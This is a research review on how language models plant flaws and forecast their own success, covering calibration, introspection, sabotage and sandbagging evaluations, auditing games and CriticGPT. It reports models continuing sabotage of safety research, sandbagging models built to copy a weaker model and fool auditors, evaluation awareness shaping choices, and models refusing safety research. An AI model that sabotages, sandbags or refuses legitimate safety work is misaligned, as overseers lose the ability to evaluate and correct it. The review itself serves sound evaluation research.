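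*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimated an 85% chance that a one-line repair to the code of OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, was correct. When the prompt told it to look for problems, it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and it lowered its estimate to 25%. The repair did fail. The model could find the mistake, but asking it to judge the repair had not been enough to make it look for one.

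The *FLAWS* pipeline also relied on a kind of forecast, keeping only errors that a copy of the model predicted reviewers would find less than about 20% of the time. In the final test, the five reviewing models found an average of 22% of GPT-5's remaining errors and 32% of Gemini's. Chance matches may have inflated these figures, but both models probably overestimated how hard their errors were to find, especially since the search had already removed many of the easier ones. The pipeline discarded the errors that the models predicted reviewers would catch, so the results can't show whether reviewers would have caught those more often.

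### Success without self-knowledge

Success is not safe evidence that a model knows its own work either, because a model can produce a convincing student error simply by making one. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) gave models 3,202 multiple-choice questions that real students had also answered. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, got 1,781 of them wrong. In 52% of those cases it chose the wrong option that was most popular with students, compared with the 33% expected from picking among the three wrong options at random. For larger models, the figure reached 59%. None of the models was imitating a student. They may just have been prone to the same errors, so a model could supply good distractors without knowing that they were wrong.

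A model can also succeed because a test identifies its failures. In the OpenTitan hardware designs, the model learned from a simulation which bugs had no detectable effect before it tried again. The finished bugs are therefore little evidence of whether the model could have identified the ineffective ones itself. The errors that remained in *FLAWS* are also little evidence of this ability, since filters selected them.

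A detailed request can also replace knowledge of the reader. When models planted errors of three grades for Zubeldia and colleagues, they only had to follow the researchers' description of each grade and did not have to predict what a reviewer would notice.

### Scoring a forecast

A more direct method is to ask a model how likely it is to succeed and compare its estimates with the results. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early Anthropic study, distinguished between asking a model whether an answer it has already given is true (knowledge of its output) and asking whether it would know the answer (knowledge of its ability).

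Suppose a model plants 100 bugs. It gives 50 of them an 80% chance of working and the other 50 a 40% chance. In fact, 30 of the first group work and 10 of the second. Researchers use several scores for such forecasts:

- **Overconfidence** is the average forecast minus the actual success rate, here 60% − 40% = 20 percentage points.
- **Expected calibration error** is the average gap between forecast and result within groups of similar forecasts. Here it is 0.20, because both groups are off by 20 points.
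- **The Brier score** is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect score is 0. This model scores 0.24.
- **AUROC** measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. This model scores 0.71.

A model that gave every bug a 40% chance would also have a Brier score of 0.24, so these forecasts, taken literally, are no better than always predicting the average. They do contain information, though, since subtracting 20 points from each would improve the Brier score to 0.20.

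### The case that models don't know

The most extreme overconfidence was on open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. They excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of the remaining 87, but it settled 9.

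Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models can tell if their finished work is correct. Three models each attempted 100 difficult software tasks. A separate agent, built on the same model that wrote the repair, then read it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Task | Model | Average forecast | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open conjectures, forecast before the attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |
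| Software repair, forecast after the attempt | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Software repair, forecast after the attempt | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Software repair, forecast after the attempt | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The software results are stronger evidence against self-knowledge than the mathematics results. It is hard for anyone to predict whether an open conjecture will be solved, and choosing problems by the model's forecasts tends to select those whose chances it has overestimated. The reviewing agents could read the finished repair and the whole project, yet they could barely tell good repairs from bad ones. They could not run the code, so the test covers only what they could learn by reading.

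Seeing the repair may even have made the forecasts worse. All three models ranked the tasks slightly better when they forecast from only the task description and the original project, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.64, although chance could explain the differences. In one task, the model first gave a 45% chance of success because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible-looking repair, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the repair failed.

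Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested on 1,140 short Python tasks was overconfident. They then offered models a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for correct code and costing $1 for incorrect code. They chose the tasks so that a model would succeed on half of them on average. After eight contracts, every model still expected to succeed more than half the time, even though it could see the results of all the contracts it had accepted.

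The models generally accepted contracts when their stated probabilities were above a consistent threshold and declined them otherwise, so the probabilities predicted their decisions.

Working on a task for longer didn't reliably improve the estimates either. Barkan and colleagues asked models to estimate their own success as they worked on longer software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they went on, whether or not they were going to succeed, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues instead asked a separate copy of the model that was watching the work. Its confidence fell during the task, but about equally for successes and failures.

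Stronger models seem to judge their own performance better in some tests. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success at tasks in a command-line terminal. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so by 38. But Barkan and colleagues found that stronger models did better only among the Claude models, not the GPT or Llama ones.

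### The case that they know more than they show

A model that overestimates its chances on every task can still rank the tasks by difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave itself at least a 75% chance of settling, and 5 of the other 70. Someone with a limited budget would have done well to start with the first group. The AUROC of 0.71 is very uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them from linked problems. However, most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested on short tasks also ranked those tasks by difficulty better than chance.

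The size of the overestimate depends partly on the question. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked 12 models how confident they were, how much effort a task would take and what ability it required. On the standard tasks, Phi-4-14B overestimated its success by 36 points when asked about confidence and by 8 when asked about effort. Claude underestimated its success slightly when asked about confidence and by 17 points when asked about effort, so no single wording suits every model. A poor forecast from one wording therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model knows, as does a failed attempt to plant a flaw.

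Some of this knowledge may never appear in a model's answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measured activity inside two open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B. This activity predicted which of its own errors a model would detect, even after allowing for the model's stated confidence. It also predicted which errors the model could correct, which nothing in its visible behaviour did. This is probably the best evidence that models have information about their mistakes that they don't report. But the study used trivia and short reasoning questions, so the finding may not apply to bugs in large programs.

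A model can also make a good forecast without introspection. It might expect to fail at a task because the description is long, and an outsider could predict the same. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) therefore sets two conditions for introspection. The model's report has to depend on internal states that nobody could infer from the input, a condition the paper calls privileged access. The model also has to represent those states as its own, not just react to them.

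Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment that seemed to show introspection. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well, so the task didn't require privileged access. In the other, researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from such tests that models have "at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness", with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an insertion in these trials too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than the insertion itself. The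 researchers could not test the Claude models this way, so those models may be better at telling the difference.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that other results are mixed. Models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models with the same information did. But models' judgments about whether a sentence is grammatical tracked their own internal probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

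If a model correctly predicts that a planted bug will fail, the prediction is useful to someone who needs the flaw, even if the model made it by rereading the code rather than by introspection. Privileged access matters for the claim that a model knows itself, because a different model could make any prediction that doesn't depend on such access.

### Imagining someone weaker

Models are also poor at judging what people will find difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, had 21 models rate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT. The ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with real students' results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. GPT-5 scored 0.34 and the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.44, so models that were better at solving questions were not necessarily better at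 judging their difficulty.

Asking the models to answer as weak students usually changed their accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT math fell from 92.4% to 91.4%. Li and colleagues call this a "curse of knowledge". Among the third of medical questions that students found hardest, more than 90% of the models solved seven out of ten.

They also conclude that models can't identify their own limits, because the difficulty ratings hardly predicted which questions a model would get wrong (the average AUROC was 0.56, and GPT-5's was 0.67). This doesn't follow, because the models were estimating difficulty for students and had the correct answer in front of them. A model that knows it could solve a question but rates it as hard for students would do badly on this measure.

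Models can reproduce a pattern through simulation even when they can't predict it directly. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, models estimated what percentage of American pupils would answer each mathematics question correctly, and their estimates had almost no correlation with the real results (between −0.14 and 0.14). When models instead answered the questions as a classroom of simulated pupils, the combined results of the three best models had correlations of 0.75 to 0.82 with the real ones.

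Weaker solvers generally gave better simulations, so part of the pattern may reflect the models' own difficulty with the questions rather than any knowledge of weaker students. The simulated pupils' most popular wrong answer also matched that of real pupils on only 31% to 47% of questions. Picking a wrong option at random would match about a third of the time on four-option questions. The models that Liu and colleagues tested, which were trying to answer correctly, mostly did better than the simulated pupils, although on different questions.

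There is little evidence on whether a model can predict how a weaker model will behave. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asked 17 leading models to predict from training data whether weaker models would turn out misaligned, or behave in ways their developers didn't want. All 17 did worse than a forecaster trained for the task. In a test of self-forecasting, the AUROC was 0.448, slightly below chance, but the paper notes that this may reflect how hard such forecasts are in general rather than a lack of introspection.

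### The missing experiment

None of these studies asks a model to plant a flaw and then predict what will happen to it. An experiment that did so could work like this:

1. A model plants one flaw in each of 200 pieces of work, for a reader named in the request. It gets one try and can't run any tests.
2. Before any check, it gives the probability that the flaw works. It also gives the probability that each of several readers will find it, such as a fresh copy that knows there is an error, a fresh copy that has to write a general review, a different model, and a human expert with 20 minutes.
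3. A different model sees the original and altered work and makes the same forecasts.
4. Tests or specialists establish which flaws work, and all the readers examine all 200 pieces, along with some unaltered ones.
5. The researchers score both sets of forecasts, separately for whether the flaw works and for each reader.

Unlike *FLAWS*, the experiment must keep the flaws that the model expects to fail, because otherwise nobody can check whether those forecasts were right. It includes unaltered pieces to identify readers who object to everything, since they would also find every flaw. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports that models reviewing their own work detected the most errors but did not improve the final answers, so a high detection rate alone can be misleading.

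The prompts from Barkan and colleagues would need little change. They asked for a single percentage and warned that failing after a prediction of success would be "a very costly mistake". The researchers could also ask for a forecast before the model writes the flaw, to test whether it can predict its ability and not just judge its finished work. For short tasks, they would have to switch off the model's private reasoning, as Barkan and colleagues did, because the model could otherwise finish the work before making its forecast. Several wordings would be worth trying too.

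With 200 flaws, half of which work, an AUROC of 0.70 would be uncertain by about 0.07 in either direction. That sample is large enough to distinguish real knowledge from guessing but not to detect small differences between models.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| The model predicts well which flaws work but not who will find them | It knows its work but not its readers |
| It ranks the flaws well, but its probabilities are too high | It has useful knowledge, and a simple correction would make the forecasts usable |
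| The different model forecasts just as well | The forecasts rely on what anyone can see in the work, not on privileged access |
| The model correctly predicts that readers will find its flaws | It knows its work and its readers but can't produce, or didn't try to produce, a better flaw |

The last result would refute the argument from failure, since the model would have failed at the task while knowing that it would. The researchers could then let the model revise any flaw it expects a reader to catch. If the revised flaws fool more readers, the model already had the knowledge it needed but did not use it when responding to the original request.

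## What do weak or fake flaws do to the studies built on them?

Researchers usually plant flaws to measure something else, such as how well a reviewer finds errors or whether an auditor can pick out a faulty model. The reviewer's score will be too low if some of the planted flaws don't work, and too high if most of them are easy to find. Both problems can occur in the same study, and researchers can't detect either from the score alone.

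### How the score goes wrong

Suppose a reviewer checks a set of programs that all carry the label "flawed", but a share m of them is sound because the planted bug does nothing. The reviewer flags a really flawed program with probability d and a sound one with probability f. The study will then measure

measured detection = (1 − m)d + mf

With m = 0.15, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the score is 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.695. The reviewer finds 80% of the real flaws but scores 69.5%, because it loses points for correctly passing sound programs that were labeled as flawed.

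A value of 0.15 for m is not especially pessimistic. When Biswas and colleagues had two people check planted errors in research papers, the two agreed that 63% were valid. If none of the other 37% were real errors, the same reviewer would score 54%.

Fake flaws can also rank reviewers in the wrong order. With m = 0.15, a careless reviewer that finds only 75% of real flaws and objects to half of all sound programs would score 0.71, higher than the better reviewer. A reviewer that objected to every program would score 1.00, however many of the flaws were fake.

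Easy flaws cause the opposite error. Suppose 93% of the flaws in a test are easy and the reviewer finds 95% of them, but it finds only 30% of the hard ones. Its overall score is

0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.30 ≈ 0.90

In *FLAWS*, filters removed 93% of GPT-5's errors as too easy, so a study without such filters might contain a similar mix of easy and hard flaws. If the reviewer lost all ability to find hard flaws, its score would fall only from 90% to 88%. In a test with 200 flaws, chance alone can move the score by about 4 points in either direction, so the loss would probably go unnoticed.

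### Sabotage: able or willing?

Weak flaws matter most in tests of ability, which tell a model to sabotage some work and measure whether it succeeds. A model that plants flaws badly in such a test looks safer than it is. Weak flaws matter less in tests of willingness, which measure whether a model sabotages work when it has the opportunity but hasn't been asked to.

Anthropic published a set of sabotage evaluations in 2024 and now includes tests of related abilities in the system cards it releases with new models. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 completed a harmful side task in about half of its attempts in one setting when told to, although most attempts in every setting either failed or attracted a monitor's attention. Much of the models' success came from an automated search for better prompts, so an evaluator who used only the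 standard prompt would have underestimated most of the models.

Such results are used as evidence in broader arguments about safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misaligned models with the claim that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It also lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes. A failed attempt at sabotage supports the claim only if the evaluators got the model to perform at its full ability.

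Planted flaws can also show how far to trust a search that finds nothing. Anthropic had a grader model look for sandbagging in 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1 taking tests of dangerous abilities. The grader rated none above 1 out of 10. If it recognises every case, the true rate of sandbagging on those tests is probably below 3/800, about 0.4%. If it recognises only 30% of cases, that upper limit rises to about 1.25%. Running the grader on transcripts with planted sandbagging would show which limit is closer, but only if the planted cases were as hard to recognise as real ones.

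The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has concentrated on whether models are willing to sabotage research. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, tested four Claude models as research agents on safety projects that they had opportunities to undermine. None did so unprompted. In a second test, each model took over a project partway through, after earlier actions had begun to undermine the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. In most of the Mythos Preview cases, the model's reasoning didn't match what it then did or said.

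The second test depends on planted flaws, because somebody has to produce the work that has started to go wrong. If the earlier actions don't harm the research, a model that continues them isn't committing sabotage. A model might also behave differently if it recognises that it didn't write the earlier steps. Kirk and colleagues measured this recognition and found little of it in any of the four models.

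Refusals make these results harder to interpret because they leave no work to inspect for sabotage. In an earlier AISI study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues varied the purpose of the research, the kind of work, how independently the model worked and whether the project might lead to the model's own replacement. They found no confirmed sabotage in four models, but Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused to take part in safety research. If a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and sabotages none of the other 60, its true sabotage rate on tasks it accepts could still be as high as about 5%, compared with 3% if it had accepted all 100 and sabotaged none.

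*Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows how much the scenario affects models' behaviour. Gemini models worked in 17 simulated settings that gave them a reason to commit sabotage, and they misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. Many of these cases came from models pursuing their goal or playing a role too eagerly. When the researchers made the settings more realistic and removed nudges towards misbehaviour, the rate usually fell close to zero.

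The models may behave well because they are rarely inclined to commit sabotage, or because they recognise a test. UK AISI found that models could still reliably tell alignment tests from ordinary use when prompted to. A blog post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a more direct measure from Anthropic. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. As cheema points out, these figures don't show how much the choices changed or in which direction.

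Tests of ability are less prone to this problem, because a model told to plant a flaw has less reason to hide that it can.

### Did the hidden fault exist?

An auditing game is fair only if the supposedly faulty models really are faulty. If a supposed saboteur never sabotages anything, an auditor who clears it is right but is still scored as wrong.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a game with three saboteurs and two benign models, all versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. The researchers made the saboteurs by telling a model to sabotage Anthropic's projects, removing the instruction and the model's private planning from the transcripts, and training on what was left. The saboteurs therefore learned from flawed work that a model had produced on request.

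For two of the saboteurs, the instructions for generating training data specified sabotage that a monitor would not easily detect, but some of the examples were blatant anyway. These weak flaws in the training data limit what the game can test. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this limit, calling the saboteurs "overt" and warning that subtler ones would be much harder to catch.

They confirmed the faults by giving all five models tasks that were not in the training data. A grader model then looked for two things in the responses:

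- any flaw that might indicate sabotage
- clear signs of sabotage, such as destructive actions that no honest mistake could explain.

The benign models also produced some flaws of the looser kind, so a count of those flaws means little without a benign model for comparison. On the stricter measure, the benign models scored zero and all three saboteurs scored higher. The grader was the same model as one of the benign models, which makes it less independent, though recognising deleted files as damage takes little judgment.

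An automated auditing agent then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor with two hours to use the results classified all five models correctly. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time. The auditor put the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each actual saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Without the human, the agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent usually flagged the other two saboteurs' incriminating transcripts correctly, but there were too few of them to raise the averages much. If 1% of transcripts score 9 for misbehaviour and the rest score 3, the average is 3.06. The auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Averages can also hide a reviewer's weakness when most of the flaws are easy.

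Taylor and colleagues confirmed their hidden faults more rigorously in the sandbagging game described in the first section. Besides requiring the 10-point gain with a password, they ruled out passwords that could help with the task itself. The gain also had to be statistically significant on 100 questions, using a test that counts only the questions where the password changed the result. For example, a model would pass if the password turned 15 wrong answers right and 5 right answers wrong. With 25 and 15, the gain would still be 10 points, but the model would fail because chance could easily explain it.

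Under a second rule, no benign model could score more than 5 points below the model it came from, since a larger drop might itself be hidden underperformance. Together the two rules address both kinds of wrong label, faulty models that work normally and benign models that underperform.

The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly in the first phase of the final game, and two after it was allowed to train them. Before the second phase, it was confident that only one model, Cedar, was safe to deploy, but Cedar was one of the two sandbaggers.

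Cedar was hard to catch because it had learned to copy a real weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. One question listed some furniture and 11 musical instruments, including five trombones, and asked for the number of instruments. Cedar correctly answered 11 when given its password. Without the password, it answered 8 because it counted the trombones as one instrument and included the chairs after writing that it would ignore them. The weaker model made similar mistakes and answered 6.

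Taylor and colleagues report that models trained this way were harder to detect than those trained on the output of a model told to underperform. In a trial game, where the red team made only a token effort, reading transcripts and varying prompts worked on most of the models, but these methods failed badly in the final game. If the researchers had stopped after the trial, they would have rated the methods much more highly.

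The two games can't be compared directly as tests of auditors, because one team faced models that did not try to hide their sabotage and the other faced models built to defeat the audit. Five models per game is also too few to estimate how often either kind of audit would succeed.

### Two checks for a backdoor

A backdoor needs two checks, one that it stays inactive without its trigger and one that it activates with it. In the gradebook from the first section, the trigger is a pupil's name. The ranges could be right or wrong both with and without that name, so a tester could see four combinations.

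| Without the trigger | With the trigger | What the researchers have |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | A working backdoor |
| Wrong | Wrong | An ordinary bug |
| Right | Right | No fault |
| Wrong | Right | A fault that the trigger switches off |

If the researchers skip the check with the trigger, some of their "backdoored" systems may have no fault. A detector that correctly passes these systems will lose points, as in the first calculation above. If they skip the check without the trigger, some of the backdoors may be ordinary bugs that any test would reveal, and the detector will get credit for finding hidden faults when it found only obvious ones.

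Each check needs enough trials. If the gradebook gives no wrong answers in 300 ordinary tests, the fault could still appear in up to about 1% of ordinary cases. If the fault appears in only 40% of cases with the trigger, a tester who tries the trigger once has a 60% chance of missing it.

The researchers should also give the trigger to an unaltered copy of the system, because an odd name might crash any gradebook, even one without a backdoor.

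The models in the sandbagging game belong in the last row of the table, because they underperformed by default and a password restored their ability. The checks also have to cover the right tasks. One of the two sandbaggers underperformed only on computer security exercises, so on the game's other tests it would have looked like a model with no fault.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

Weak or fake flaws can do more lasting harm in training data than in a test, because the model learns from them. If training rewards a critic, a model that points out mistakes, for "finding" a bug that has no effect, the critic learns to object to correct code. If all the bugs are easy to find, training never rewards it for finding hard ones.

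OpenAI ran into these issues with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) planted bugs instead of relying on the mistakes already in ChatGPT's answers, because many answers have no serious mistake. When an answer does have one, the people rating the critics' reviews may not notice that a review has missed it, and they may struggle to check an obscure complaint. A planted bug gives raters a known mistake to look for, and they agreed with each other more often when they had one.

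OpenAI paid contractors to plant the bugs by editing ChatGPT's code. After each edit, they wrote up the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also ran an existing critic on the code three times and were supposed to keep the bug only if the critic missed it at least once.

That rule is more lenient than it sounds. If the critic finds a bug with probability q on each run, the bug passes with probability 1 − q³. A bug that the critic finds half the time passes 88% of the time, and one it finds 80% of the time still passes 49% of the time. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce the rule strictly, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the research team to find. Contractors who saw the critic catch a bug would have known to try something less obvious.

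Another risk is that planting a bug leaves traces of the edit, so a critic could learn to recognise tampering instead of mistakes. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests that the traces were not obvious, though larger models did better.

The planted bugs were useful for training. In an automated evaluation, critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. But the critics looked better when tested on planted bugs than on natural ones. Raters preferred the models' reviews to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, compared with 63% of the time on code with natural bugs.

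The natural bugs came from answers in which a person had already noticed a clear problem, so they were probably easier for people to find. The planted bugs, which had passed a filter based on what a critic missed, were harder for people to find. Neither figure shows how the critics compare with people on all the mistakes ChatGPT makes.

The critics also raised more false alarms than people did, and the critics that invented more bugs tended to catch more of the real ones. Scoring critics on detection rate without false-alarm rate therefore favors those that list more complaints. People working with CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone and caught a similar number of bugs.

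McAleese and colleagues saw the difference between planted and natural bugs as a serious limitation. They suggested training models to plant bugs that resemble a model's own mistakes, but left this to future work. Chen and colleagues used reversed bug fixes, which come close to this idea, but these imitate human mistakes and serve to train models to repair code rather than review it.

Others rely on the wording of the request. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) prompts a model for a realistic bug of a given type and forbids easy ones, such as typos or variables used before they are defined. This rules out only the easy bugs that the researchers thought of, while a trial with a reader, like the one the contractors ran, can also catch others.

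### Planted bugs in the classroom

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues, 2026) compares planted bugs with natural failures in ordinary teaching at the University of Auckland. It analyses 2,636 sessions by 917 students on an introductory C programming course. The students described a task to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the code. If the code failed hidden tests, the student received it unchanged, with its natural bug. If it passed, the same model wrote up to five faulty versions, and the student received the first one that compiled and failed a test.

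When none of the five worked, the student received the correct code. The published counts therefore give a pipeline yield for each task:

| Task | Correct programs that received a bug |
|---|---|
| Count the negative numbers in a list | 77% |
| Find the last zero in a list | 97% |
| Sort part of a list | 75% |
| Spread 1s across the rows and columns of a grid | 83% |
| Add two binary numbers | 94% |
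| All tasks | 86% |

Even for very short programs, an older small model with five tries failed about one time in seven. One common bug in the counting task, removing the counter's starting value of zero, may help explain the low yield there. In C, the counter then starts with whatever is in memory, which is sometimes zero, so the faulty program may pass its tests.

The students found the planted bugs much easier to deal with. The table covers the first faulty program in each session.

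| | Planted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved at the next attempt | 89.9% | 51.2% |
| Resolved, when the student edited the code | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| Resolved, when the student wrote a new prompt | 87.7% | 43.3% |
| Median size of the student's edit, in characters | 4 | 24 |

The gap between planted and natural bugs doesn't show that planting a bug makes it easy to fix. A planted bug appeared only after the student had written a prompt that produced correct code, so the student had usually understood the task and needed only a small repair. A natural bug often meant that the prompt was wrong. The two kinds of bug were also spread unevenly across tasks. On binary addition, the hardest task, 93% of first responses contained a natural bug and fewer than 4% a planted one. But the gap remained within each of the other four tasks, so the uneven spread can't explain all of it.

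The figures for new prompts are especially hard to compare. Pădurean and colleagues counted a new prompt as successful if its code would have passed the tests before the system planted another bug in it. A student facing a planted bug had just written a prompt that met this standard, so they could often meet it again by asking for much the same thing.

The students also knew that the model was likely to make mistakes, and they could see the failed tests. The study therefore doesn't show whether they would have noticed the bugs in code they had reason to trust. About half agreed that the bugs were easy to find and fix, and many said the exercise had helped them read and debug code. Pădurean and colleagues didn't test whether the students had learned more than they would have without the exercise.

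Given the 39-point gap, a debugging test made only of these planted bugs would overestimate students' skill. It would suggest that nine in ten can fix faulty AI code at the next attempt, when only about half did so with the natural failures.

In the OpenAI study, by contrast, the planted bugs were harder for people to find than the natural ones. The filters can explain much of the difference. OpenAI's contractors tried to defeat a critic, while the classroom system accepted the first small change that made a test fail. Whether planted flaws are harder or easier to find than natural ones depends on how researchers select both, so a result from one pipeline is weak evidence about another.

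### What a study should report

Readers can correct for many of these problems if a study reports the right numbers. Suppose researchers ask a model to plant bugs in 1,000 programs and use those programs to test a reviewer. The figures below are invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusals | The model refuses 30 of the 1,000 requests |
| Single-attempt rate | 450 first tries pass every check (45%) |
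| Yield after running the tests, with retries | 800 programs have a bug that makes a test fail |
| Yield after removing easy bugs | 600 programs remain |
| Independent check | Experts examine 100 of the 600 and find 15 sound |
| False alarms | The reviewer objects to 10% of unaltered programs |
| Human-made comparison set | Programmers plant 100 bugs in programs of the same kind |

Refusals need their own row because they show what the model is willing to do, and readers can't separate them from failed attempts once the two are counted together. The yields depend on the whole pipeline, unlike the single-attempt rate, which describes the model. Giving the yield after every filter also shows how strongly the researchers selected for difficulty and which reader they had in mind.

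The independent check should come from someone other than the model that planted the flaws, or a copy of it. Together with the false-alarm rate, it allows a reader to correct the reviewer's score by turning the first formula around:

d = (measured detection − mf)/(1 − m)

If the reviewer scores 69.5%, its corrected detection rate is (0.695 − 0.15 × 0.1)/0.85 = 0.80. The accuracy of this correction depends on how well the experts' check estimates the share of sound programs. Finding 15 sound programs in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true share between about 9% and 23%, which puts the detection rate between about 76% and 88%. If the experts had examined only 20 programs, the range would be much wider.

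The correction does not address easy flaws. The study should report the detection rate separately for easy and hard flaws, and a reviewer other than the one being tested should judge the difficulty. If the tested reviewer helps decide which flaws are hard, its own blind spots determine the result, as happened to some extent in *FLAWS*.

The human-made set gives readers a baseline for the model's flaws. It should use similar programs, similar sizes of edit and the same filters, because a difference in any of these could affect the results regardless of who planted the flaws. A sample of natural mistakes is worth adding where one exists, along with an account of how people first noticed them. If the reviewer finds 80% of the model's bugs but only 55% of the programmers', the 80% figure is a poor guide to how well it will find bugs that people plant.
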